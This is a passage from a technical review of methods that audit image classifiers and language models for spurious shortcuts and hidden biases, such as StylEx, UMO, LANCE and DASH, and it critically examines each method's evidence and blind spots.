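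*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, which is that an ordinary generator may never learn to draw the details a target model depends on. Its method, StylEx, trains a StyleGAN together with the target model. The generator receives the target model's output for each training picture and is penalized whenever the target model gives a different output for its reconstruction. A program then varies the generator's internal controls one at a time, keeps the one with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures that control explains and repeats this on the rest. People described each change in one to four words. For the control with the strongest effect on an age classifier, all of them used the word "glasses".

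Lang and colleagues ran the same search in an ordinary StyleGAN to see what the special training contributed. They counted how many of 1,000 pictures got a different label when the program altered up to ten controls.

| Target model | Flipped with an ordinary StyleGAN | Flipped with a StyleGAN trained on the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
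| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The ordinary retina generator produced only healthy eyes, so a search inside it found nothing. An auditor who used it would have found no problem with a classifier whose output StylEx could flip every time. For faces, the special training made almost no difference, presumably because the features that matter to an age classifier are large and common enough for any face generator to learn.

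### How UMO works

StylEx needs a new generator for every target model, and it needs people to name the changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid both in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (UMO). UMO uses ready-made generators, which saves a lot of work but gives up the protection that helped with the retina pictures.

The search starts with a generated picture $x = G(s)$, where $s$ holds the generator's settings, and adds an edit $\Delta s$ to produce $\hat{x} = G(s + \Delta s)$. The edit is the same for every picture it applies to, so it should come to represent a general change such as adding a smile. The program adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible:

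$$L(\Delta s) = L_{\text{flip}} + 10\,L_{\text{CLIP}} + 100\,L_{\text{structure}} + \lVert \Delta s \rVert_1.$$

The edit should make the target model give the opposite answer ($L_{\text{flip}}$) while CLIP still assigns the picture to the same class ($L_{\text{CLIP}}$). The picture's structure should stay similar ($L_{\text{structure}}$), and the edit should be small (the last term, which sums the absolute changes to the settings). The weights of 10 and 100 don't show which term matters most, because the terms have different scales.

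Wang and colleagues showed what the terms do by removing them one at a time, using a gender classifier deliberately made to depend on smiling. Without the CLIP term, the search changed the person's apparent gender. Without the structure term, it altered the contrast, and without the size term, it made needless changes around the eyes. With all four terms, it removed the smile.

A target model can have several weaknesses, so UMO optimises several edits at once. For each picture, it tries them all and improves only the one that works best, which lets the edits specialise. (The appendix pseudocode picks the edit with the largest target loss, which would be the least effective one, but this is presumably a mistake.) In a run with four edits on a gender classifier, one edit raised the contrast and changed the skin tone, another raised the exposure, and the other two added and removed smiles.

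UMO then looks for words. It encodes each picture with CLIP before and after the edit and subtracts, which gives a difference $\Delta h$. As ZOOM does, it also subtracts the encodings of phrases with and without an attribute, which gives a difference $\Delta t_i$ for each attribute $a_i$ in a candidate bank, the list of words available for matching. The score of an attribute is the average match between the two:

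$$S(a_i) = \mathbb{E}\,\langle \Delta h, \Delta t_i \rangle.$$

UMO averages over pictures and over two generators, a StyleGAN and a diffusion model. It ranks the attribute with the highest score first. For the remaining places, it multiplies each score by a measure of how much the word differs from those already chosen, because otherwise all five words in the report might be about lips.

There is some direct evidence that this free search finds failures that a typed list misses. Wang and colleagues retrained an age classifier on ZOOM's pictures and attacked it with UMO. The classifier withstood the attack on 9% of pictures after 25 search steps and on none after 100. Some of the successful edits may have been new mixtures of attributes on ZOOM's list, but the result shows that retraining against a typed list gives little protection from a freer search. A classifier retrained on UMO's pictures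 withstood the same attack on 96% of pictures after 100 steps, though this was again tested only against UMO's own kind of edit.

### Where the list comes back

The user no longer types any attributes. Instead, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the candidate bank. For faces, it produced 33 categories, most with several values, ranging from hairstyles and eyebrow treatments to the lighting of the photograph. The bank is much broader than the eight words in ZOOM's main experiment. Its lighting and background categories include "harsh", "backlit", "indoor" and "busy", but it has no word for contrast, exposure, blur or the colour of the backdrop.

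In the run with four edits, for example, the search found that contrast and exposure affected the gender classifier, but UMO could not have reported either by name from this bank. It would have had to give the closest available words, perhaps "pale" or "harsh". UMO also shows the edited pictures, so an attentive user could still notice what had changed, but a person would then have to name it, as in StylEx.

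In one of the paper's own checks, Wang and colleagues took an eyeglasses classifier with a planted dependence on lipstick and added 15 misleading candidates to the bank. "Lipstick" still came first, with a score of 0.127. Ranked by score alone, the next were "full lips" (0.111), "lip gloss" (0.102), "wide lips" (0.095) and "bleeding lips" (0.090). If "lipstick" had been missing from the bank, "full lips" would have come first with a score almost as high, and the user would have had no warning that it was wrong.

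UMO also has no cut-off below which it reports that nothing in the bank fits. For a model that finds the outlines of cars in pictures, its best match was "dirt road", with a score of 0.085. That is lower than the score "bleeding lips" got for a change that involved no blood. Scores from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but a user who sees only a ranking can't tell whether the top match fits well or just better than the others.

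Wang and colleagues mention that UMO could build its bank from the whole vocabulary of the Brown Corpus, a large collection of American English texts, and say they chose GPT-4 for efficiency and concision. A bank that large would close many gaps, but it would also contain far more terms like "bleeding lips".

Most later methods still use some kind of vocabulary. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, replaced StylEx's specially trained generator with a general text-to-image model and had a vision-language model list the attributes before the search. They concede that this list may miss relevant features, especially in specialised fields. *SCALEX* (2025), which looks for biases in diffusion models, interprets latent directions by matching them to written prompts, but it also has a clustering step that needs no predefined categories.

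The search itself can also miss shortcuts, most likely those that the target model shares with CLIP. Suppose CLIP treats lipstick as evidence that a face is female. Adding lipstick to a man's face will then shift CLIP's classification, so the CLIP term will discourage the edit, even if the target model depends on lipstick and UMO ought to report it. There may be quite a few shared shortcuts, since both models usually learn from photographs that people have taken and published.

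The preference for small edits creates a different gap, because a new background or a turned head changes much of the picture and so is penalized more than a change to the lips. The bank includes words for both ("outdoor", "profile"), but a word can score well only if the search makes the corresponding change. Pose is a realistic example, because with one of the face generators that Li and Xu used, pose affected their gender classifiers more than age, smiling or eyeglasses did.

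### Objects that generators leave out

Even a search without penalties could find only changes that the generator can draw. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied what several GANs fail to draw. Using a network that assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, they compared how much area each kind covered in 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones. A generator of church pictures drew too few people, cars and fences. Of three generators trained on the same bedroom photographs, StyleGAN came closest to the real distribution, but it still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

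Bau and colleagues studied what happens to objects missing from a generator's pictures. They took real photographs containing such objects and searched for the closest picture that the generator's later layers could produce. The whole generator can't produce anything that these layers can't produce on their own. The same procedure reproduced the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so differences between a real photograph and its closest match probably come from the generator and not from a failed search.

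The generator omitted objects entirely rather than blurring or distorting them. Where large human figures should have been, it filled the space with more of the scene. Rarity can't fully explain this, because the church generator was worse at generating people than fountains, even though people were more common in its training pictures. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still describes the omission of whole object classes as a tendency of GANs.

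A generator that leaves people out is worse for a stress test than one that draws them badly. A tester who sees a distorted figure knows that the generator has trouble with people, but a tidy, empty bedroom gives no sign that anyone is missing. Li and Xu ran their bedroom search in a StyleGAN-family generator trained on the same collection of photographs, and found that the number of beds affected the classifier. If the classifier had instead failed when somebody was in the room, the search would have been much less likely to find that failure.

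### Does a second generator help?

Wang and colleagues use two generators so that they depend less on the quirks of either. To test whether the choice of generator matters, they diagnosed a cat-dog classifier with each one separately, using a GPT-4 bank of 88 attributes. The same six attributes ranked highest both times: eye colour, vertical pupils, dark fur, pointed ears, long whiskers and a collar. ZOOM, which works from a typed list, also found the first four.

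Luck can't explain this, since two random choices of six words from 88 would match about once in 540 million tries. But apart from the generator, the two runs shared almost everything, including the target model, the loss, the bank, and the use of CLIP to check the class and match pictures to words. If CLIP tends to mislabel some other change as pointed ears, it will do so with both generators.

Most of the six attributes aren't shortcuts. Cats have vertical pupils, for example, so a good classifier should respond to them. The collar is the clearest shortcut. Kazimi and colleagues, using Stable Diffusion XL, also found that adding a collar made their classifier more likely to predict "dog". They suspect that dogs wore collars more often than cats did in the training pictures.

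Agreement of this kind is good evidence that the collar isn't an artefact of one generator, but much weaker evidence that the two generators together cover every relevant condition. Suppose each leaves out 30% of the relevant conditions. Only 9% are missing from both if the omissions are independent, but the full 30% are missing if both generators leave out exactly the same conditions.

Generators trained on the same photographs are likely to be closer to the second case, because neither can draw what the photographs never show. Wang and colleagues do not state what their generators were trained on. Shared training data wouldn't make the omissions identical, though. The three bedroom generators that Bau and colleagues compared were trained on the same photographs but differed in what they left out and how much.

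Averaging the scores also favours attributes that both generators can draw. If an attribute scores 0.10 with one generator and the other can't draw it, its average is 0.05, which puts it behind an attribute that scores 0.06 with both. Averaging may therefore rank too low the very findings for which a second generator would be useful. Ranking attributes by their higher score would avoid this, but it would let more quirks through.

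### Three planted shortcuts

Wang and colleagues tested UMO mainly on planted shortcuts. As in ZOOM's test with bangs, they trained each classifier on an unbalanced selection from CelebA. The pictures for a gender classifier showed 10,000 smiling men and 10,000 unsmiling women, but only 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. They linked eyeglasses to lipstick and age to bangs in the same way. UMO analysed 1,000 pairs of pictures for each classifier. It ranked "smiling" first for the gender classifier and "lipstick" first for the eyeglasses classifier, both by a clear margin, and "bangs" second for the age classifier.

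UMO can report only words in its bank, so the bank must have contained all three planted attributes. The version printed in the appendix includes smiling and lipstick but not bangs. A shorter sample in the main text lists bangs among the hairstyles, so the researchers evidently had more than one version of GPT-4's list. The presence of these words isn't surprising, because the prompt told GPT-4 that the analysis concerned CelebA, and the planted attributes came from that dataset's published labels.

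These tests therefore can't show how often the bank contains the right word, because it did for every attribute tested. If GPT-4's bank covered half of the shortcuts that classifiers learn in practice, UMO would miss at least half of them and still get a perfect score on these tests. The evidence is also weak for shortcuts that are in the bank, because a method that succeeds only 37% of the time would still get three out of three in one series of tests out of twenty. The cases were also favourable, with very strong links to plainly visible features that face generators draw well.

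The problem goes beyond UMO. A researcher who plants a shortcut by selecting photographs needs them to be labelled for the attribute, which means the attribute already has a name. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) notes that evaluations of explanation methods often rely on partly synthetic data with known spurious signals. Planted shortcuts can still show that a method works at all, but a test of discovery would have to be harder. As with ZOOM, the simplest version would omit the planted word and test whether a user could work out the answer from the remaining words and the pictures. Another would plant something that hardly anyone would list, such as the background blur that Adebayo and colleagues used.

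The bank omits at least one real candidate, the visible area of hair. *Attention IoU* (2025) mentions this and hair length as biases that researchers have found in CelebA, although the dataset has no labels for either. Of the two, GPT-4's list covers only hair length, with "short", "medium" and "long".

### The brown hair finding

The best evidence that UMO can find something unsuspected comes from a small failure in the age classifier test, where "brown hair" ranked above the planted "bangs". Wang and colleagues then found that 85.82% of the brown-haired faces in CelebA were labeled "young". They concluded that UMO had uncovered a strong spurious correlation already in the data.

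They deserve credit for checking, and the result points in the right direction. Nobody had planted brown hair or asked about it, and an auditor typing a list for ZOOM could easily have left it out. But *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) reports that about 77% of all faces in CelebA are labeled "young", so brown hair raises the share by only 9 percentage points.

The age classifier also learned from a selected set in which young and old faces were equally common. In a balanced set, the same association would make about 64% of brown-haired faces young, if selecting by bangs didn't alter it. Among faces with bangs, 99% were young, so relying on bangs would have helped the classifier far more than relying on brown hair. The labels are also unreliable. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label faces independently, and only 12 of 40 common attributes reached 95% consistency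 (*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*).

Brown hair may have come first because the classifier did learn the weaker association. But giving bangs to a brown-haired person also adds brown hair to the picture, and CLIP may have matched part of that change to "brown hair". In that case, UMO found the planted shortcut twice under different names. Or the edit may have turned grey hair brown, and grey hair is a reasonable cue for an age classifier to use.

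Testing the classifier on real photographs could show whether it uses brown hair as a shortcut. If it does, it should misclassify older people without bangs as young more often when their hair is brown than when it is black. Wang and colleagues counted labels in the dataset, which shows that the classifier could have learned the association, but not that it did.

Their appendix repeats this kind of check for classifiers trained on all of CelebA, but uses the dataset's own labels as the bank. They report that all of the top ten attributes for age and for gender had an imbalanced distribution. For age, most attributes would be expected to be imbalanced, because most faces in CelebA are young. For gender, they found that straight hair and black hair were evenly split between men and women, but counted them as imbalanced because most men have neither, although the same is true of most women.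 Figures in *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) imply that 21% of CelebA faces have straight hair and 24% have black hair.

Almost any attribute would pass such a check, so it can't separate real findings from false alarms. Tools of this kind may raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanation methods indicated reliance on an artefact even in models that did not use it. A fairer check would apply the same counts to the ten attributes at the bottom of UMO's ranking. If those looked just as imbalanced, the counts would not support the top ten.

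## When a language model proposes the attributes: LANCE and its successors

A language model can write the list of attributes instead of the auditor. UMO used GPT-4 to name changes that a search had found. LANCE, another 2023 method, uses a language model to decide what to change in each picture, and later methods have applied the idea to other kinds of test. These methods have found weaknesses that nobody had listed beforehand, such as an image classifier's apparent dependence on the breed of dog pulling a sled. But language models leave things out too. In the most direct measurement so far, a search that could move away from the language model's suggestions found up to twice as many groups of failures.

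### How LANCE edits a photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from real photographs with known labels. One of them shows huskies pulling a dog sled. A captioning model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, here "husky" to "schnauzer". An image generator then edits the photograph to match the new caption. With schnauzers in front of the sled, the classifier ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled.

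The language model is LLaMA-7B, a small model that the researchers trained on about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5. It can change five things in the caption: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background (including the weather) or the type of image, for example from a photo to a painting. A program discards an edit if the new words are too close in meaning to the words they replace, or so close to the correct label that the edit could change the right answer.

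The harder step is to change the dogs and leave the rest of the photograph alone. Like Xing and colleagues, Prabhu and colleagues run a diffusion model backwards from the photograph and then forwards again. The forward run tends to drift away from the original, because the sampler exaggerates the prompt's effect and small errors grow. The researchers correct this by adjusting the input behind the noise estimate that the network makes without a prompt. At each step $k$ they choose this input, $\varnothing_k$, to minimise

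$$\lVert z_{k-1} - S_{k-1}(\hat{z}_k, \varnothing_k, c) \rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the original caption, $z_{k-1}$ is the point the process should reach on its way back to the photograph, and $S_{k-1}$ is the point it actually reaches from its current position $\hat{z}_k$. Once the generator can reproduce the photograph, the program runs it with the new caption, but for part of the process it reuses the internal maps that fix the original layout. A new background needs less of this reuse than a new dog, so the program tries six settings.

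CLIP then checks the result. The program compares the change in the picture, from $x$ to $x'$, with the change in the caption, from $c$ to $c'$:

$$\cos\bigl(E_I(x') - E_I(x),\; E_T(c') - E_T(c)\bigr).$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's encodings of pictures and texts, and a high value means that the picture and its caption changed in the same direction. (The paper prints one minus this value and keeps the pictures that score high, which would select the worst edits. This is presumably a slip.) The edited picture must also match the new caption better than it matches the old one.

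### Accuracy before and after the edits

Prabhu and colleagues chose 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context, among them dog sled, howler monkey and seat belt. They used 50 photographs of each, 750 in all, and ended up with 781 edited pictures. The table gives the share of pictures for which each target model's top prediction was correct.

| Target model | Original photographs | Reconstructed, no edit | One random word changed | LANCE |
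|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

All four models were 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate on LANCE's pictures. The control was photographs that the generator reconstructed using their original captions. Accuracy hardly changed on these, so the generator does little harm when it reconstructs a photograph without editing it.

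But an edit disturbs a picture much more than a reconstruction does. On FID, a measure of how far a set of pictures differs statistically from the originals, the reconstructions scored 13.6 and LANCE's pictures 55.4. The random-word baseline is a fairer comparison because its pictures scored 51.6. Against that baseline, the drop for CLIP shrinks from 8 points to less than 2, while ResNet-50 still loses almost 5. When accuracy is measured on five guesses instead of one, the random edits lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 and CLIP slightly more than LANCE's edits did.

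The table may also leave out some of the photographs. Every accuracy figure for the originals is possible with 576 pictures, but most are not possible with 750. The researchers may have dropped the photographs for which no edit survived the filters. If so, LANCE left nearly a quarter of its original photographs untested.

### What people saw in the edited pictures

Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited pictures, ten for each kind of edit, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pictures averaged 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to the edit, and 3.7 for whether the requested change appeared. Background edits scored lowest on the last question, at 3.3, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture.

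Background edits also had the largest effect on the target models' confidence, and some of that effect may come from changes to the object itself. Like ZOOM's scores, the measure of this effect averages absolute changes, so any disturbance adds to it.

The raters thought the original label was still plausible for 95% of the pictures. The other 5% could account for a good part of the drop in accuracy, since a model is right to stop predicting "space bar" when an edit has turned the typewriter into a stapler.

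The generator also added stereotypes that weren't in the captions. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race, and "stylish" led to added makeup. When a woman became "middle-aged", her clothes changed as well. These confounding shifts are hard to catch automatically because the picture matches its new caption. Raters flagged about 2% of the pictures for ethical problems, and the researchers then checked all 781 by hand and removed eight more. But these checks were for objectionable pictures, so they could miss confounding shifts that weren't objectionable.

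### How open is the list?

Prabhu and colleagues describe LANCE as covering "an unconstrained, automatically discovered set of attributes", which is fair compared with ZOOM, where a user types every word. But LANCE is still constrained, first by its five kinds of edit. The researchers call these "by no means exhaustive" and mention camera angle and lighting as possible additions, so somebody still has to decide which kinds of change are worth testing.

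The captioning model further limits the possible edits, because edits to the subject or object can replace only what the caption mentions. The language model can add an adjective or a new background, but it has no instruction to remove something the caption left out. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a captioning model would probably describe the horse and the field but omit the tag, so no edit would target it. The dog-breed finding depended on a caption that happened to name the breed. If the caption had mentioned only "dogs", the language model might have replaced them with reindeer and never changed the breed.

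Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are also hard to describe in words. A slight colour cast or the texture of a surface can affect a classifier's predictions, but few captions would mention either.

Filters then discard some of the edits. When the researchers checked 500 captions by hand, they nearly always agreed with the caption filter. But a dog breed is fairly close in meaning to "dog sled", and a stricter threshold might have rejected "schnauzer" along with the edits that change the label. The picture filter keeps only changes that CLIP detects, so subtle attributes are less likely to pass. The language model wrote about 35,000 edited captions for ImageNet photographs, but the paper doesn't give the number that went on to the generator.

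LANCE also chooses its edits independently of the target model. The researchers criticise fixed benchmarks for this, yet their language model is never given a target model's answers, and they apparently tested all four models on the same 781 pictures.

### The dog-breed finding

To find patterns across images, Prabhu and colleagues group the edits for each class by meaning and examine the groups that change the target model's confidence most. They report that ResNet-50's confidence depends on background colour for "howler monkey", on whether the image is a photograph for "sunglasses", and on the type of vehicle for "seat belt". The howler monkey result agrees with an earlier diagnostic dataset. The seat belt result is more doubtful because the researchers describe the change of vehicle as barely perceptible, so the model may well have reacted to something else that the edit disturbed.

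The best finding is the effect of dog breed. Nobody had put breed on a list of attributes to test, and ordinary test photographs couldn't have revealed the effect, since they presumably show mostly the usual sled dogs. The result makes sense, because few of the training pictures can have shown schnauzers pulling sleds. ResNet-50's confidence also fell when the new dogs belonged to other popular sled-dog breeds, so the cause isn't just that schnauzers are unusual sled dogs.

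The evidence is thin, however. The 781 edited pictures are divided into 15 classes with five groups each, so an average group contains about ten. ImageNet also has separate classes for many dog breeds, including schnauzers, so "schnauzer" is a defensible answer for a picture of schnauzers pulling a sled. Photographs of unusual breeds pulling real sleds could settle the question, but Prabhu and colleagues rely on edited ones. LANCE did produce a new, specific suspicion that others can check, which an attribute list from CelebA could not have done.

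### Starting from a description of the task

LANCE still needs labelled photographs to edit. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) is designed for someone who has downloaded a classifier but has no labelled data. It prompts a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a short description of the task and the name of a class. The model proposes attributes that might matter for that class and several values for each. For birdhouses, one attribute is shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical.

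The language model then writes a caption for each value, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". The program doesn't generate pictures. It retrieves 20 existing ones per caption, either from a collection of 12 million captioned images or through the search engine Bing, and treats the caption as the correct label. This avoids the quirks of an image generator but brings in those of a search engine. For each value $b_j$ of an attribute with $n$ values, the method computes

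$$\phi_j = A(b_j) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} A(b_k),$$

where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on the pictures for that value. A positive score means that the classifier does better on this value than on the others.

ResNet-50 did better on minibuses by day than at night, and better on pictures without reflections. A ViT classifier did better on rectangular birdhouses than on spherical ones. A face classifier that detects high cheekbones did better when people smiled and worse when they looked angry. These results are plausible, but a failure on "spherical birdhouses" may also mean the search returned pictures of something else. In a test on CelebA, only a little over 40% of CLIP's top-ranked pictures had both requested attributes.

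Twenty pictures per value is also very few. Guimard and colleagues count a bias as detected when the score reaches 0.05 in either direction. With two values, a difference of one picture is enough. If a classifier is right 80% of the time for both values, chance alone will produce a difference at least that large in about 84% of cases.

Their own evaluation fits this concern. They used ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation photographs with 16 annotated factors such as pose and background, to identify the biases of four classifiers. The method detected 7.5% to 11.2% of these biases with the right direction and 7.2% to 12.0% with the wrong direction, so when it found a real bias, it was wrong about half the time on whether the attribute helped or hurt the classifier. It did better on CelebA, with 10.8% to 12.3% right and 6.9% to 7.8% wrong. On both datasets it found more of the annotated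 biases than another method that looks for keywords in captions of misclassified pictures, even though that method had labelled data.

### Testing the decisions of language models

The same approach works on text, where editing is easier. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. They looked for attributes that affect a model's decisions without appearing as a factor in its written reasoning.

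Their program groups the applications for a task by similarity and picks 30 varied examples. OpenAI's o3 reads these, but not the target model's answers, and proposes attributes that might influence a decision. For each attribute, another language model writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without, and a third checks that nothing else important has changed. The program then counts how often the target model's decision flips in each direction. If the attribute made no difference, the two counts would be about equal, and a statistical test measures how far they depart from that. The program drops an attribute if the target model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

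Most of what they found was familiar. Several models favoured women, Black candidates or members of minorities by a few percentage points. An earlier study by Karvonen and Marks had found gender and race biases on the same résumés with attributes chosen by hand. The new findings were these:

| Attribute | Task | Increase in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish language skills | Hiring | QwQ-32B: 4.0 |
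| English without errors | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.8; Gemma 3 12B: 3.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.4; Gemma 3 12B: 3.3 |

A list built around legally protected groups would have missed all three. But only the Spanish result comes from a dataset that somebody had already audited by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues created the loan applications themselves, so there was no earlier list that could have missed the loan effects. The loan results are still more convincing, because both Gemma models showed both effects, and when the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, each effect appeared in four runs.

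The Spanish result is harder to interpret. In the published example, the version with Spanish also gains experience in translating documents, an extra qualification. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 0.7 to 2.6 points, while adding skill at operating equipment raised it by 1.9 to 2.8, so at least that model may prefer longer lists of skills. The researchers also compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of them and French and German had little, which they interpreted as a sign of an ethnic or cultural component. But none of these differences passed the full statistical procedure, and the four models didn't include QwQ-32B, the model with the original finding.

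The study also shows how much a prompt shapes the list. The instructions told o3 to watch for factors that shouldn't matter, "e.g., protected attributes or incidental metadata", so it is unsurprising that o3 proposed gender and race. As with images, a proposed attribute can still fail at the editing step. For hiring, the quality check removed 167 of o3's 260 proposed attributes because the edited résumés differed in other ways too.

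A longer list also makes the real biases on it harder to confirm. To avoid false alarms, Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of attributes they test. With 90 attributes, each one needs a p-value below about 0.0006.

### What the lists leave out

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that the language model doesn't propose. Neither they nor Prabhu and colleagues measured how often this happens. Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 secret biases in a model and found 34, but they took the planted attributes from their own pipeline's list, so the right word was already available, as in the tests of ZOOM and UMO.

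Guimard and colleagues came closer, because their annotated biases came from outside the language model. Their method missed 77% to 85% of these biases, but that figure covers more than omissions from the list. A bias also counted as missed if the language model proposed it but the retrieved pictures didn't reveal it, or if its wording differed too much from the annotation for an automatic comparison to match them.

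In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They asked GPT-4 for things that often appear alongside an object, and found, for example, that one model tended to report birds wherever there was a feeder. To check that the choice of language model didn't matter, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B for lists. Between 42% and 52% of these models' suggestions had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list.

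Hosseini and colleagues find this overlap reassuring, but it also suggests that GPT-4's list contains only roughly half of the things that such prompts could bring up. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch contained about half the fish in the lake. The estimate for GPT-4's list is too low if the comparison overlooked synonyms, and too high if language models tend to produce the same things, which seems likely because they learn from much the same text.

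The three models' printed lists for the howler monkey, one of LANCE's classes, include water, branches, fruit, insects, vines and dozens of other things from a rainforest. None includes a fence, a cage or a person, although plenty of monkey photographs come from zoos. The models seem to have described where howler monkeys live, which isn't always where people photograph them. The lists also omit background colour, which affected ResNet-50 in LANCE's test. The models were asked for physical objects, so colour was unlikely to appear, and in the full method a later filter removes suggestions such as "sunlight" because an object detector can't locate them. Hosseini and colleagues accept such losses because they value reliable findings more than complete ones.

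Language models also repeat themselves when they should be proposing new hypotheses. *HypoSpace* (2025) tests them on problems for which the full set of acceptable hypotheses is known. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, covered only 60% to 70% of that set. Across the models tested, the main problem was duplicates rather than invalid answers. Newer models may do better, but nobody can run the same test for a real classifier, because nobody has the full set of hypotheses for one.

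The best evidence comes from an experiment that used the same suggestions in two ways. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for real images in which a model that answers questions about pictures sees an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, they had Llama 3.1 70B write 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause this mistake. In one version of the method, they used the descriptions directly to retrieve images from a collection of several billion. In the other, they used each description only as the starting point for an image generator and then adjusted the generated picture $q$ to minimise

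$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes} \mid q) - \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid q)\bigr).$$

The first term pushes the target model towards reporting that the object is present. The second keeps a separate object detector from finding the object in the image. The researchers then retrieved real images similar to the resulting image. In both versions, they kept only images that fooled the target model and grouped similar ones together.

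| Target model | Clusters from the descriptions alone | Clusters after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 2,001 | 3,229 |

The kinds of failure differed too. For the object "dam", the descriptions led to four clusters, all of waterfalls or other water. The adjusted pictures led to these and also to cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench. A person or a language model listing things that might be mistaken for a dam would probably not include bare feet.

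Augustin and colleagues point out that a text search can fail to retrieve the right images even when the description is good, so the second version may have found some of the extra clusters simply because searching with a picture works better. But the images it found also tended to lie further from the nearest description in CLIP's space, so at least some of the difference comes from conditions the language model hadn't proposed. The object detector made few mistakes. When people checked a sample of PaliGemma's failures, they found the object in 5.2% of the images and couldn't decide in another 7.8%.

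The second version finds failures without explaining them. A cluster from the first version usually comes with an explanation, because the description already connects the scene with the object. For example, the second version found that PaliGemma detects leopards in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the cause may be "leopard beads", which have a spotted pattern, but the beads in these pictures are a different kind.

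## When failures are sampled first and described afterwards: the Imagen search

ZOOM, PromptAttack and LANCE all choose what to vary before the target model has made any errors. In 2022, Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind reversed this order using Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. Their search generates many ordinary pictures of an object, keeps the ones the target model gets wrong, and then looks for what they have in common. It needs no list of attributes to test, and it found conditions that almost never appear in Imagen's pictures unless the prompt specifies them. But it missed a much larger weakness, which the researchers found by writing a prompt themselves.

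### From wrong answers to captions

The search begins with a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The researchers loosened the setting that controls how closely Imagen follows the prompt, so that its pictures would vary more. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet then labels each picture. The result counts as a failure only if none of the classifier's top three guesses is the right label or a close relative of it, so confusing two similar insects doesn't count.

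A program sorts the failures by the wrong label the target model gave and groups pictures that look alike. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes the pictures in a few short sentences, and the program combines the sentences that best fit the whole group into a caption. This caption becomes a new prompt for Imagen. If the target model fails much more often on the new pictures than on the plain ones, the caption counts as a finding. The program then tries each sentence by itself and drops adjectives, which in one example shortened "it is on a yellow flower" to "it is on a flower".

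To explain why the classifier $f$ gives a particular wrong label $\bar{y}$ to pictures of $y$, the search looks for a caption $z$ with

$$P(f(x) = \bar{y} \mid z, y) \gg P(f(x) = \bar{y} \mid y).$$

The second round of pictures is essential, because a caption can describe a failed picture accurately without mentioning what caused the failure.

People still made several of the choices. Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random but chose by hand which wrong label to pursue for each: snow leopard for Persian cats, bee for flies and chainlink fence for crayfish. Each of these labels made up well under 1% of the failures in its class. For Persian cats, snow leopard accounted for about 0.2% of failures, while lynx appeared in 87%, so a program that picked the most common wrong label would have started with lynx. Choosing the label also hints at the cause, since anyone who asks why a classifier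 labels a crayfish as a chainlink fence will half expect to find a net in the image.

The researchers also gave Flamingo three example captions, for web photographs of penguins, a celebrity and some kittens, and all three mention colours. In a larger run with 36 more pairs of true and wrong labels, 24 of the 36 captions that the search found mention a colour. Flamingo may tend to mention colours anyway, and colour does affect classifiers, but the three examples probably influenced which attributes it mentioned.

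### Cats, flies and crayfish

The table gives the main results. For each row, Imagen generated pictures until the classifier had given the chosen wrong answer 20 times, so the number of pictures varies widely between rows.

| Pictures | Any failure | Chosen wrong answer | Pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
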